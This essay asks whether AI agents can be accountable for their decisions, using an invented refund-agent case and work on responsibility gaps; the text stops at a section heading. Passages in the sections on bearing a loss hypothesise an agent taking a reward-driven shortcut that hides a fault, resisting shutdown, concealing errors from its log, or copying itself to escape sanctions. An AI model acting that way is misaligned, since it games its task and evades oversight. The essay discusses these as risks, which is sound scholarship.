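# Can an AI system be a responsible party? Authority and accountability when AI does the work

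## Authority, responsibility and accountability when an AI does the work

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal with little step-by-step direction from a person. Companies now use agents to approve refunds, change code and send messages, which gives software a kind of authority that used to belong to employees. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, judge and impose consequences. People who are given authority are normally accountable for how they use it. It is unclear whether an AI agent could ever be accountable for what it does and, if not, whether some person or company is always accountable in its place.

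### A refund agent and the people behind it

In an invented case, an online retailer of household goods lets an AI agent decide refund claims. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and approves or refuses any refund of up to $200. Larger claims go to staff. The agent decides 5,000 claims a month, so it could approve as much as $1 million in refunds each month. This is an ordinary task for current AI agents. Fintech News Singapore lists processing transactions and making payments among the things they can do.

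Four parties are involved in building and running this agent. The developer is the AI company that built and trained the model. The company has never seen the retailer's returns policy. The designer is a software firm that built the refund application by writing the model's instructions, connecting the model to the order database and coding the $200 limit. The deployer is the retailer, which chose to use the agent and whose money the agent pays out. The operator is the retailer's refunds team, which watches the logs, handles complaints and can switch the agent off. Real companies often combine these roles, and legal usage differs. *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, for instance, uses "operator" as an umbrella term that includes deployers, importers, distributors and providers. "Provider" is the Act's nearest term for a developer.

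The retailer promises refunds within 30 days of delivery. A customer orders a $180 coffee machine, receives it 12 days later, and asks for her money back 25 days after that, when it stops working. The agent counts 37 days from the order date and refuses the refund.

Authority is permission to take decisions or actions that bind or affect others, and the agent has it, since its refusal stands until somebody overturns it. Responsibility is broader and belongs to whoever an outcome is rightly traced to, morally or by role. If the designer's instructions told the model to count from the order date, the refusal traces to the designer, and perhaps to whoever at the retailer approved the instructions. Accountability may fall on someone else, such as the manager of the refunds team, who wrote none of the instructions but has to explain the refusal to the customer. Liability is the legal duty to pay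 for or repair a harm, and the retailer may owe the $180 even if nobody there did anything wrong.

People often confuse these ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing on who must legally compensate overlooks much of what matters about responsibility, including whether anyone answers for what happened. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountable parties, who step forward to answer for a harm, from liable parties, who compensate for it. It adds that institutions sometimes designate an accountable party who did not directly cause the harm, because that party has the money to pay, can give an explanation or holds a senior position.

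### How delegation works between people

Before the retailer bought the agent, a clerk decided these claims. The directors had given the head of customer service power over refunds, and the head had given the clerk power over those up to $200. The directors and the head each kept the right to ask how the power they had delegated was used. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes the same arrangement in parliamentary government in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each group accounts to the one that delegated to it.

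Bovens's definition of accountability, now a standard one in writing about algorithms, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and "the actor may face consequences". Bovens insists on the last element because, without possible consequences, the actor has only supplied information and has not been held to account. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation.

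The head of customer service could ask the clerk why she refused the coffee machine, hear that she had misread a date, reverse the decision, and warn her, retrain her or take refunds away from her. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. But the pattern in the clerk's case recurs across the fields the paper surveys. In the version it takes from the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, one party transfers some decision-making power to another and keeps the right to demand justification and impose a sanction, which can include taking the power back.

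The retailer can also take power back from an AI agent within seconds. But in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that the retailer loses an incentive that acts before the decision. A clerk who knows she may be fired for careless refusals has a reason to check the date now. When the agent errs, the retailer can rewrite its instructions, lower its limit or replace the model. Any of these may improve later decisions, but none gave the agent a personal stake when it decided. DeBardeleben calls this an accountability asymmetry, because the consequences fall on the people and institutions around the system and not on the component that selected the action. The argument is conceptual, and the asymmetry would remain even if the agent made fewer wrong refusals than the staff ever did. DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure on people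 is often weak and not always fair.

Researchers differ on whether handing a task to software counts as delegation in the full sense. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how such hand-overs fail, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task on a user's behalf, without including accountability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero at Google DeepMind, says delegation must assign responsibility along with authority, and so it "implicates accountability for outcomes". The retailer has finished delegating under the first definition once the agent has its database access, but under the second it still has to settle who will answer for the refusals.

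Supervision is the obvious way to settle this, and whether it is practical depends on the size of the job. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can oversee effectively, and ask how many agents a person can watch without tiring or missing errors. If checking a refund takes three minutes, checking all 5,000 takes 250 hours a month, which is more than a full-time employee works and may be most of the labour the retailer bought the agent to save. In practice the refunds team will read the complaints and a sample of the refunds.

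### The argument in four steps

The case for sending responsibility back to people runs as follows.

1. The AI agent exercises authority: it takes decisions that bind the retailer and affect its customers.
2. A responsible party must pass three tests. It can explain what it did, it can bear the loss, and it can promise correction and keep the promise.
3. The AI agent passes none of the three.
4. So responsibility returns to the people and organisations that designed, built, deployed and operated it.

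Few would dispute that the refund agent exercises authority. If it fails the tests, it is a quasi-agent, which means it acts and decides within a workflow but no one can hold it to account.

The three tests have precedents in earlier work. Explanation is the core of Bovens's definition, and bearing a loss is one of the consequences an actor may face under it. The promise of correction resembles an item in a list of remedies that Cranefield and Oren report from work on public services: put the error right, sanction those responsible, compensate the victim, and guarantee that the failure will not recur. Together, the tests require more than Bovens does, since he requires no promise and his consequences need not involve money. A reader who thinks the promise excessive can drop it with little effect on the argument, because a responsible party must pass every test and failing one is enough to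 disqualify the agent. The claim that the agent passes none is therefore stronger than necessary.

The tests don't require the actor to be human, either. Bovens allows an organisation to be the actor. The retailer, for example, explains itself through its staff, pays from its own account and makes promises through its contracts and policies. Not being a person is therefore not enough to rule out the AI agent. Cranefield and Oren ask what a software agent would need to give accounts, demand them from others and improve as a result, though they offer a research agenda, not a working system.

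The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. If a responsible party must pass the tests and the agent fails them, it follows only that the agent is not a responsible party. To show that the people or organisations behind the agent are responsible, the argument also needs the premise that whenever the agent does harm, at least one of them meets the conditions for being responsible for it. On the account of blame that Cooper and colleagues take from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, meeting those conditions means having caused the harm through a faulty action.

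Sometimes the premise is true. If the designer wrote "30 days from the order date", the designer put the fault in the instructions and can explain the refusal, pay for it and correct the text. But suppose the instructions were right and the model miscounts in one claim out of 500, which makes ten wrong decisions a month. The developer never promised perfect arithmetic. The designer tested the application on past claims and found an error rate below the clerks'. The retailer relied on those tests, and its refunds team reads a random sample of 100 claims a month, which will usually contain none of these errors. Each party acted with reasonable care, but the customer is still short $180, and perhaps nobody can tell her why the model went wrong on her claim. When nobody meets the conditions of responsibility for a harm, philosophers call it a responsibility gap.

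The law could make the retailer pay anyway. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for a range of such harms because it moves the cost of bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. That is a good reason to require payment, but requiring it does not make the retailer a wrongdoer or provide an explanation.

Saying that responsibility "returns" to humans assumes that it left them. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) quotes a formulation on which moral responsibility, in whatever sense, cannot shift to "autonomous" technology. On that view, it never left the humans. Even so, a task can end up with no one answerable for it. When software replaces the clerk who used to answer for refunds, her duty to answer does not automatically pass to the software firm or the refunds manager. Cooper and colleagues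 warn that software that displaces people may also displace accountability.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further in *No One to Blame*, arguing that in some arrangements no effort can produce an accountable party. They treat accountability as a status that institutions confer, much as a company's rules make someone a director, and they look for arrangements in which no available actor is fit to hold it. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derived 20 warning conditions, then found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. They examined only this agent, chosen partly because of a well-documented incident, so their results cannot show how common such arrangements are. Their work counts against assuming that responsibility returns automatically, but they allow that people can make accountability possible again by changing the arrangement.

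Official guidance tends to present the fourth step as a settled principle. In January 2026 Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents that emphasises that "humans are ultimately accountable", according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework's details imply that responsibility has to be assigned deliberately. According to the law firm summary CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, organisations should allocate responsibilities inside the company and with outside parties such as model developers, and should give users enough information to hold the organisation to account.

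### The maxim and the four barriers

The argument is older than AI agents. Its best-known early version is a page of capital letters, supposedly from an internal IBM training in 1979, which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a Twitter post of February 2017, apparently its first appearance online. Someone reportedly found the page among their father's work papers. The person who posted it confirmed the 1979 date and later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archivist searched the collection several times without finding the page, but branch offices commonly produced material that never reached the archive, so its absence proves little. The page may well be genuine, but the only evidence for its date and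 source is the word of the person who posted it.

Lawyers have cited the maxim anyway. The law firm Baker Botts attributes it to IBM, using Willison's post as its source for the text, and then inverts it to argue that because the computer cannot be accountable, those who deploy it may be. The firm was writing about a California statute that stops defendants from pleading that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot, without success. The inversion changes the argument considerably, because the original maxim was meant to keep computers out of management decisions, while the firm accepts that computers make such decisions and looks for someone else to hold accountable.

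In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why that search so often fails by describing four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. In 2022 she revisited them with Cooper and colleagues for systems that learn from data. The first is "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to a system that no one can easily say whose fault a failure was. The refund agent has four parties, not counting the individuals within them, and its designer built it on a general-purpose model made by strangers. Another is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard for which nobody is to blame. Machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because every such model has some rate of error. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with 94% accuracy, whose makers can dismiss each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. The retailer could do the same with its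 ten miscounts a month.

Nissenbaum's third barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. She compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the harm but intended nothing. The fourth is ownership without liability, where companies claim full property rights in their software but disclaim, in the small print, any duty to pay for the damage it does. All four barriers concern people, while the IBM maxim concerns what a machine cannot do. Nissenbaum could fully accept the maxim and still worry that no human will take responsibility.

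### Which evidence bears on which step

Philosophical analysis is the main tool for deciding whether the three tests are the right ones, whether any AI could pass them in principle, and what a person must have known or controlled to count as responsible. It cannot establish how a particular model behaves. Researchers can investigate the claim that AI agents fail the test of explanation by changing something that influences a model's answer and checking whether the model's stated reasons mention it. These experiments don't show whether AI agents pass the tests of loss and promise.

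The fourth step needs evidence about people. Surveys, interviews and experiments can show whom observers blame and who has to explain, though the person blamed may not deserve it. Incident records show who answered, paid and made changes after an AI agent did harm. They are the closest thing to a direct test of whether responsibility returns, but they cover only failures that became public, so they can't give a general rate. Court decisions and statutes establish who is liable, even if that party is not morally at fault. Contracts and insurance policies show where the money comes from, but an insurer can pay for the coffee machine without anyone having explained the refusal.

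## Conceptual arguments on whether an AI could answer for its work

The claim that an AI agent passes none of the three tests could mean either that today's agents fail because of how companies build and use them, or that no AI system could ever pass. If the failures come from present design, a better agent might one day take over the duty to answer for refunds, but if they are permanent, the retailer will always need a person or an organisation for that job.

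### Explaining a decision

When the customer with the broken coffee machine asks why she can't have her money back, the agent can reply that the 30 days have run out. Experiments can check whether a reply like this matches what produced the refusal. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that even an accurate reply would not count as giving a reason.

Fenoglio builds on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment. When the clerk told her manager that the 30 days had run out, she committed herself to the claim that delivery had taken place more than 30 days earlier. The manager could ask for the date, and if she couldn't give one, he would trust her less next time. Brandom calls this scorekeeping, because each speaker keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to claim. Fenoglio argues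 that when a person talks to a language model, only the person keeps score. In his view, the model supplies sentences, and people decide whether they are correct, rely on them, and answer for the results.

On Fenoglio's view, a more capable model would be no closer to giving reasons, because his criterion concerns a speaker's position, not its abilities. Others must be able to challenge the speaker, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements, and the speaker must bear the consequences. He accepts research findings that models can describe habits they picked up in training and can sometimes detect a concept that experimenters have planted in their internal activity. But he argues that these findings show only a causal link between a model's internal state and its report. A fuel gauge has the same kind of link to the tank, and people don't ask it to justify its reading. He therefore describes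 the work of AI agents as delegated human agency, even when the software outpaces the people monitoring it, as in the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face.

But institutions can create positions. A person becomes a magistrate or a company director because a body of rules makes them one. The retailer could set up a complaints panel and require the agent to answer the panel's questions about any refusal. It could ask which date the agent counted from, reject the answer, reverse the refusal and suspend the agent's authority. The panel would act as the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability.

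Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could satisfy his criterion in this way, and rules out only that a model could earn the position through its own abilities. This limits his claim that the asymmetry is "not a temporary technological limitation", because it might be temporary if institutions could end it. The panel would already meet most of the criterion, since the agent would face challenges and could lose its authority. It is less clear that the agent would bear the consequences, so Fenoglio's case on explanation depends partly on whether an AI can suffer a loss.

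The panel's questions would also be pointless if the agent couldn't take them into account. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List observes that a hurricane does not become responsible for its damage just because no human is. To be fit to be held responsible, he argues, an entity must be able to judge its choices right or wrong and act on those judgements, have the information it needs to do so, and control what it does. Companies can meet these conditions through procedures such as compliance departments and ethics committees. List, borrowing a term from the philosopher Philip Pettit, calls such companies "conversable", meaning that others can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back.

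List thinks nothing about electronic hardware stops an AI system from meeting the same conditions, though in 2021 he judged that early systems were far from meeting them. Current agents appear to come closer. If the customer points out that the policy's time limit starts at delivery, the refund agent can acknowledge the error, explain it and reverse the refusal.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that exchanges like this show responsibility. He argues that a responsible party must own its actions as commitments, which is why nobody blames a person for harm done during an epileptic seizure. In his view, owning an action requires having states that mean something to the system itself, which he calls intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty, but it has not made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who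 look at it. Keshet thinks a language model's output also means something only to the people who read it.

The title of his paper refers to how a model writes. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same refund claim can therefore succeed on one run and fail on another. Keshet points out that this randomness makes the output vary but does not supply an author, even though it may look like choosing between options.

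That is correct, but it settles little. A designer can turn off the randomness, so that the software always picks the most probable word, without changing the question of responsibility. The argument depends on intrinsic intentionality. Keshet's main opponents here are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role in a system. He replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also care about the organisation between input and output, and Keshet offers no test for inner meaning that a human colleague would pass and a model would fail.

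His account of training is also incomplete. He describes models as learning to predict human text, with sampling used only afterwards. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training adjusts it according to their scores. Predicting human text is therefore only part of what shaped the model, though reinforcement learning doesn't give it commitments.

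### Bearing a loss

The refund agent has no personal stake in its decisions, which is the core of DeBardeleben's accountability asymmetry. It may still foresee how its errors will harm other people, but DeBardeleben answers that predicting a consequence is different from bearing it. DeBardeleben's example is an agent that manages a physics simulation on a supercomputer. When the simulation keeps failing, the agent may correctly predict that accepting less exact results will let the run finish but will also hide a fault in the physics. If the deployment rewards finished runs strongly enough, the agent may accept them anyway. A scientist would know that taking this shortcut might damage her career. The agent faces no such risk, and better prediction might only help it find shortcuts whose harm appears later.

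DeBardeleben thinks good training only partly makes up for the missing stake. He compares alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, to a moral upbringing, which helps, but which societies back with institutions that can investigate people and limit their future authority. Making the company liable also fills only part of the gap, in his view. Liability gives the retailer a reason to take care, but it affects a particular refusal only if the retailer has already turned that care into some control on the agent. He recommends that the process proposing an action should not be the only one to approve it. For the retailer, this could mean a separate check of the delivery date before any refusal goes out.

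Designers could try to give an AI agent something to lose. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational software agent to devote more effort to goals for which it could face sanctions. DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might respond to penalties this way, but he notes that most current ones have no lasting preferences about themselves, and he doubts that designers should give them any. A system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects.

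If the refund agent treated every overturned refusal as a threat to its continued use, it might check dates more carefully, but it might also word its refusals to discourage appeals or leave the delivery date out of its log. Clerks hide mistakes too, and a retailer that hires people has to accept that, but it doesn't have to buy an agent with a motive for concealment. DeBardeleben says penalties would help only if the surrounding institution imposed them reliably and without giving the agent new reasons to evade control.

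An easier way for an AI to bear a loss might be to pay for harm from its own assets, as a company does even though it has no body to imprison. List gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List argues that the law might have done so by holding the company itself responsible, with penalties against its assets or its permission to operate. If a court can penalize a company this way, it could in principle do the same to an AI system that had assets.

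The comparison with companies is weaker on who bears a penalty. When a court fines a ferry company, shareholders lose money and directors may lose their jobs, and some of those people can change how the company runs its ships. List acknowledges that people make up a company but usually only cause an AI system to exist. He thinks an AI can be even more independent of people than a company is, so its responsibility need not reduce to theirs. But this independence is a disadvantage for penalties, because an AI system has no members through whom a fine could change its conduct.

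How much this matters depends on whether the payment is meant to compensate the victim, deter future carelessness or express blame. Money set aside in an AI's name would serve some of these purposes better than others. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest such a fund in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* and call it a "digital peculium". In Roman law, the peculium was a fund that an owner let a slave do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to its value. The modern version would be registered capital or insurance to cover the damage an AI agent might cause.

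A fund like this, or a bond, could compensate people adequately. If the retailer sets aside $20,000 and the agent's ten miscounts a month cost customers $150 each, the fund can repay everyone for just over 13 months. Customers get the same money whether or not the loss means anything to the agent. The Roman cap on liability is more worrying. If a faulty update led the agent to refuse 500 valid claims of $150, customers would lose $75,000, and a fund capped at $20,000 would leave them $55,000 short. To protect them, the retailer would have to stay liable for the rest, so it would still bear the loss and the fund would be a convenient way to pay.

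A bond would also deter the retailer, which would have put up the money and so would have a reason to test the agent. It would deter the agent only if the balance mattered to the agent's goals. Leibo and colleagues cite a game-theoretic argument by Salib and Goldstein that AIs with property would have something to lose, so sanctions could deter them as they deter companies. This could hold for an agent that earns money and spends it on its own projects. The refund agent has no use for money, and giving it a reason to want money would bring back DeBardeleben's worry about evasion.

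A penalised agent might also copy itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of a failed business sometimes start a "phoenix company" to escape its debts. To prevent this, Leibo and colleagues suggest giving agents permanent registered identities. The companies that supply the underlying models would check a register of sanctions before serving an agent.

Blame is harder to express through a fund, because the fund pays out equally for wrongdoing and for bad luck. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that accountability requires an understanding of others' capacity to suffer, which an algorithm without feelings cannot have. Giving an AI money would not give it that understanding. Her argument may also rule out blaming companies, which people readily do even though a company has no feelings of its own, but her supporters could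 answer that a company's staff have them. Leibo and colleagues mention that punishment can also satisfy people's need for justice after a harm. Punishing an AI might do that, but it could do so even if the AI didn't understand what was happening, so people's satisfaction would not show that the AI deserved the punishment.

### Promising correction

The clerk who misread a date can promise to check the delivery date in future, and she will remember the promise tomorrow. A language model on its own is stateless, meaning that it keeps no record between uses. Chat programs appear to remember a conversation because they send the earlier messages back to the model with each new one. If the agent apologises to one customer and promises to count from the delivery date, the promise has no effect on the next customer's claim unless other software carries it over.

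Designers can add that software, which saves notes in a file or database and inserts them into the model's input when they are relevant. With it, the agent could record that it must count from the delivery date and would find the note whenever it handled a claim. That would usually be enough to keep a simple promise. It wouldn't prevent the miscount in one claim out of 500, because the agent had the right rule and misapplied it. To fix that, the developer could retrain the model, which means changing the numerical values that determine its output, or the designer could add a date calculator. The agent may suggest either remedy but can't carry it out.

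Engineers have to correct the agent, and DeBardeleben notes that even its continuity from one task to the next is usually provided by the infrastructure around it. Leibo and colleagues add that a single agent may combine a base model from one company, further training by another and data from a third, so it can be unclear which company should make the correction.

They also describe an online community of people who have romantic relationships with AI companions. When a developer replaces the underlying model, the new one may respond very differently to the same saved conversations, and to some users this feels like a death. The retailer would face a more mundane version of this problem. The agent's notes would remain after an upgrade, but a different model would have to read them and keep the promise.

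Human promises have some of the same weaknesses. The clerk may rely on a notebook, and her employer can change the policy or dismiss her before she keeps her promise. But nobody else can delete her memory of the promise, and she largely decides whether to check the delivery date. An agent controls only as much of its memory and instructions as its designer allows. Designers could allow more, such as by protecting the agent's notes from deletion, but the retailer would then find it harder to correct the agent when a note was wrong.

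Even a protected memory would not satisfy Keshet. He points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. A memory shared between conversations might let an agent notice the conflict and drop one of the statements. But Keshet's deeper objection is that the model does not regard either statement as binding, and this objection again depends on his view of intrinsic intentionality.

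In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) uses promise theory to work out who can promise what. He and others have developed this theory of cooperation over the past twenty years, at first to model software for managing computers. The theory counts any signal of what something will do as a promise, so even a door handle promises, by its shape and position, to open the door. Its basic rule is that no agent can promise on behalf of another. The refund agent therefore can't promise that the developer will retrain the model, and the refunds manager can't promise that the model will stop miscounting. She can promise only what she will do herself, such as checking more refusals, asking the designer for a date calculator and repaying anyone the agent wrongly turns away.

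Burgess also concludes from the theory that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it, because the receiver can accept or reject it. When the model recommends refusing a claim, it is responsible for the recommendation, but the agent software around it is responsible for acting on that recommendation. Burgess still gives the agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility", because he treats present agents as proxies for the intentions of the people who make or run them. He imagines people treating an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual.

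Burgess's theory is useful for locating decisions, but it requires little of a responsible party. In his sense, a door handle can break a promise even though it cannot explain, pay or improve. An AI agent could likewise be responsible for its choices in that sense while failing all three tests. The theory is also unclear about where responsibility ends, since Burgess says the end user has the final responsibility for using the service at all. That may suit a company that buys an agent, but it is hard to apply to a customer who encounters one only because she wants a refund.

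### Making room for artificial agents

Other philosophers have tried to give AI systems a moral or legal role without requiring a human kind of mind. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate being a moral agent from being responsible. They define an agent as a system that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a system qualifies depends on the level of detail at which someone describes it. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold and evil if any action violates it.

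If the threshold is granting every valid refund, refusing the refund for the coffee machine makes the retailer's agent evil. Floridi and Sanders don't require intention or feeling for an agent to be evil, so the word can apply even to an error about dates, absurd as that sounds. In their terms, the retailer could say that the agent acted wrongly, and withdraw it, without first deciding whether it has a mind. But this doesn't show that the agent can answer for its work, because Floridi and Sanders explicitly allow for moral agents without responsibility. The quasi-agent of the four-step argument could be one of them.

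List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system or its legal representatives are fit to be held responsible. They might need to be backed by assets, guarantees or insurance. Where it is unrealistic to make the AI itself responsible, he suggests that strict liability for owners or operators may be appropriate.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can fill a responsibility gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. This second objection applies to the retailer, which could sign a document accepting responsibility for every miscount but, as under strict liability, would then owe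 the money without being at fault.

Leibo and colleagues ask which obligations it would be useful to give an AI, and set aside what an AI really is. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer for practical reasons and can separate, so an AI could be subject to sanctions without having a vote. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming it was conscious.

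They model accountability on how maritime law treats ships. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because ships can do great harm while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies. An AI agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner died. If it then harmed someone, there might be nobody to sue, but a court with power over the agent itself could seize its funds or shut down its software.

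This is a good argument for giving ownerless agents some legal status, but the refund agent has an identifiable owner with money. Making the agent a legal person might even hurt customers, if the retailer could then direct them to the agent's small fund and protect its own money. Leibo and colleagues warn more generally that owners may try to avoid liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what their agent did. On their approach, society could choose a bundle of duties that prevents this, or legislators could decline to grant any status.

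Leibo and colleagues agree with Fenoglio that communities confer the standing to answer for something, and that nobody will find it by looking inside the machine. Fenoglio emphasises that communities have so far given this standing to people, while Leibo and colleagues emphasise that communities could extend it to AI systems. But a legal status would only give the refund agent a duty to explain itself, without making its explanations accurate or its promises reliable.

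### Which failures could change

Some of the agent's failures depend on institutions or design, and people could fix them without any great advance in AI. A bond or an insurance policy would provide money for victims, and designers already know how to give an agent a memory for simple promises. By Fenoglio's own criterion, an institution such as the complaints panel might even supply part of the standing needed to give reasons, although the panel would learn little from explanations that didn't match how the agent had decided.

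Other failures will probably last because people have good reasons not to remove them. Designers could build an agent that works to protect its own funds, or one whose commitments its operators can't overwrite, but the retailer would then have less control over software that spends its money. As long as the retailer can rewrite the agent at will, the agent can keep a promise about its future conduct only if the retailer allows it.

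The strongest reasons to think an AI might be unable in principle to answer for its work are Keshet's claim that a model's statements mean nothing to the model and Véliz's claim that accountability requires feeling. Both rest on disputed views about minds, and neither rules out every possible AI. Keshet's argument covers systems that learn by predicting text and produce output by sampling, so it might not apply to a system built differently. Véliz's argument would rule out any system without feelings, but it doesn't show that no AI could have them.

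It is therefore reasonable to say that the current refund agent passes none of the three tests, but no one has proved that an AI could never pass them. If the retailer added a bond, a memory and a complaints panel, the agent would come closer on all three tests, but the retailer would be supplying the money, maintaining the memory and running the panel.

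## Conceptual arguments on whether responsibility returns to people and organisations

The agent's ten miscounts a month are the hardest case for step 4, because the instructions are correct and all four parties took reasonable care. Philosophers have disagreed for two decades about whether anyone meets the conditions for responsibility in such cases. In 2026 several researchers studied the same problem by modelling how people and AI agents work together.

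### Control and knowledge

When a machine works as its manual describes, people hold its operator responsible for what it does. They usually don't if its brakes fail without warning, because the operator had lost control of it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines make this exception routine. Their makers and operators cannot predict what the machines will do, even in principle, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. One of his examples, quoted in Da Silva's survey *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), is a program that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its developers work hard to prevent missed cancers but take less care over false alarms, which can still cause a healthy patient great expense and distress.

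The argument relies on two of the standard conditions for responsibility listed in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025). A person must have had enough influence over what happened (the control condition) and must have known, or been able to know, what her action could lead to (the knowledge condition). Matthias stressed control, writing that in a growing class of cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He concluded in *The responsibility gap* that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

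Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". As Oimann and Tollon summarise it, such a weapon is competent enough to excuse its developers and commanders but not competent enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow was more willing than Matthias to give up the machines. According to Da Silva, he called for a ban on autonomous weapons partly to avoid the responsibility gap.

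The refund agent doesn't learn while it works, since its model stays the same until the developer replaces it. But nobody can predict which claim in 500 it will get wrong, and nobody steps in before the refusal goes out. The worry about control and knowledge therefore applies to it too.

In 2016 John Danaher described a narrower problem, the retribution gap. People want to see a wrongdoer punished after a serious harm, but when a robot caused the harm, there may be no suitable person to punish. Punishing the robot would achieve little, for the reasons behind DeBardeleben's accountability asymmetry. Da Silva distinguishes this problem from the responsibility gap because people can want punishment when nobody deserves it. The desire would be strong if an agent's error killed a patient, though few people would want anyone punished over a coffee machine.

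Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option will harm someone, handing the choice to a machine can spare people the anguish of making it, even if nobody then bears responsibility for the result. This is a reasonable case for delegating tragic choices, but it doesn't apply to refund claims, because each has a right answer that a careful clerk could find.

### Foreseeing an error rate

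Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap to worry about. According to Da Silva, Peter Königs calls such gaps a "philosophical mirage" because he thinks the harm AI systems do comes from recklessness or malice among their developers and users. That may describe how most failures happen, but it doesn't apply to the ten miscounts, where nobody was reckless.

Daniel Tigard replies that blame is only one part of responsibility, and that other practices, such as giving reasons, can deal with some apparent gaps. The refunds manager could tell the customer why the retailer uses an agent, which tests the retailer relied on and how to appeal. These are real reasons, but they explain the decision to use the agent, not the refusal.

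One can challenge Matthias more directly by denying that responsibility requires control at the moment of harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, uses the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car when it hit him. She is still responsible, according to the chapter, because she knew a seizure was possible, could weigh that risk against her wish to drive, and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon cannot say which mistakes it will make but knows it may kill civilians. A commander who doesn't know this is at fault for not finding out.

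The retailer knows more about its risk than the driver does. With an error rate of one in 500 and 5,000 claims a month, it can expect ten wrong refusals a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month without any is about one in 22,000. The retailer can therefore be almost certain that the agent will wrongly refuse somebody, though it can't foresee whom. This means it meets the knowledge condition for the decision to use the agent, which it also fully controlled, but not for any single refusal.

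Knowing about a risk doesn't make it wrong to take it. The driver with epilepsy could have taken a taxi, which would have been safer for everyone, but the retailer's alternative was to keep its clerks, who made more mistakes than the agent does. We can fairly say that the retailer is responsible for taking the risk and dealing with the results, but it is much harder to say that it did something wrong.

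The chapter also concedes that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Suppose a model update made the agent refuse claims that mention two products, and no reasonable test would have revealed this. The retailer would have known that updates can cause trouble, but nearly every harm is foreseeable if described vaguely enough. The chapter requires users to foresee only the kind of accident, not its time or place, so whether a gap remains here depends on how broadly one defines the kind.

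On the chapter's view, even an unfilled gap might do little damage. Blame helps keep a harm from happening again, but an engineer can often do that by repairing the system. Blame also affirms the victim's worth, but other practices can do that too, as a funeral does for a soldier. At the retailer, a date calculator would stop the miscounts even if no one were at fault, but someone would still need to be assigned to notice them and order the repair.

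### Too many people to answer

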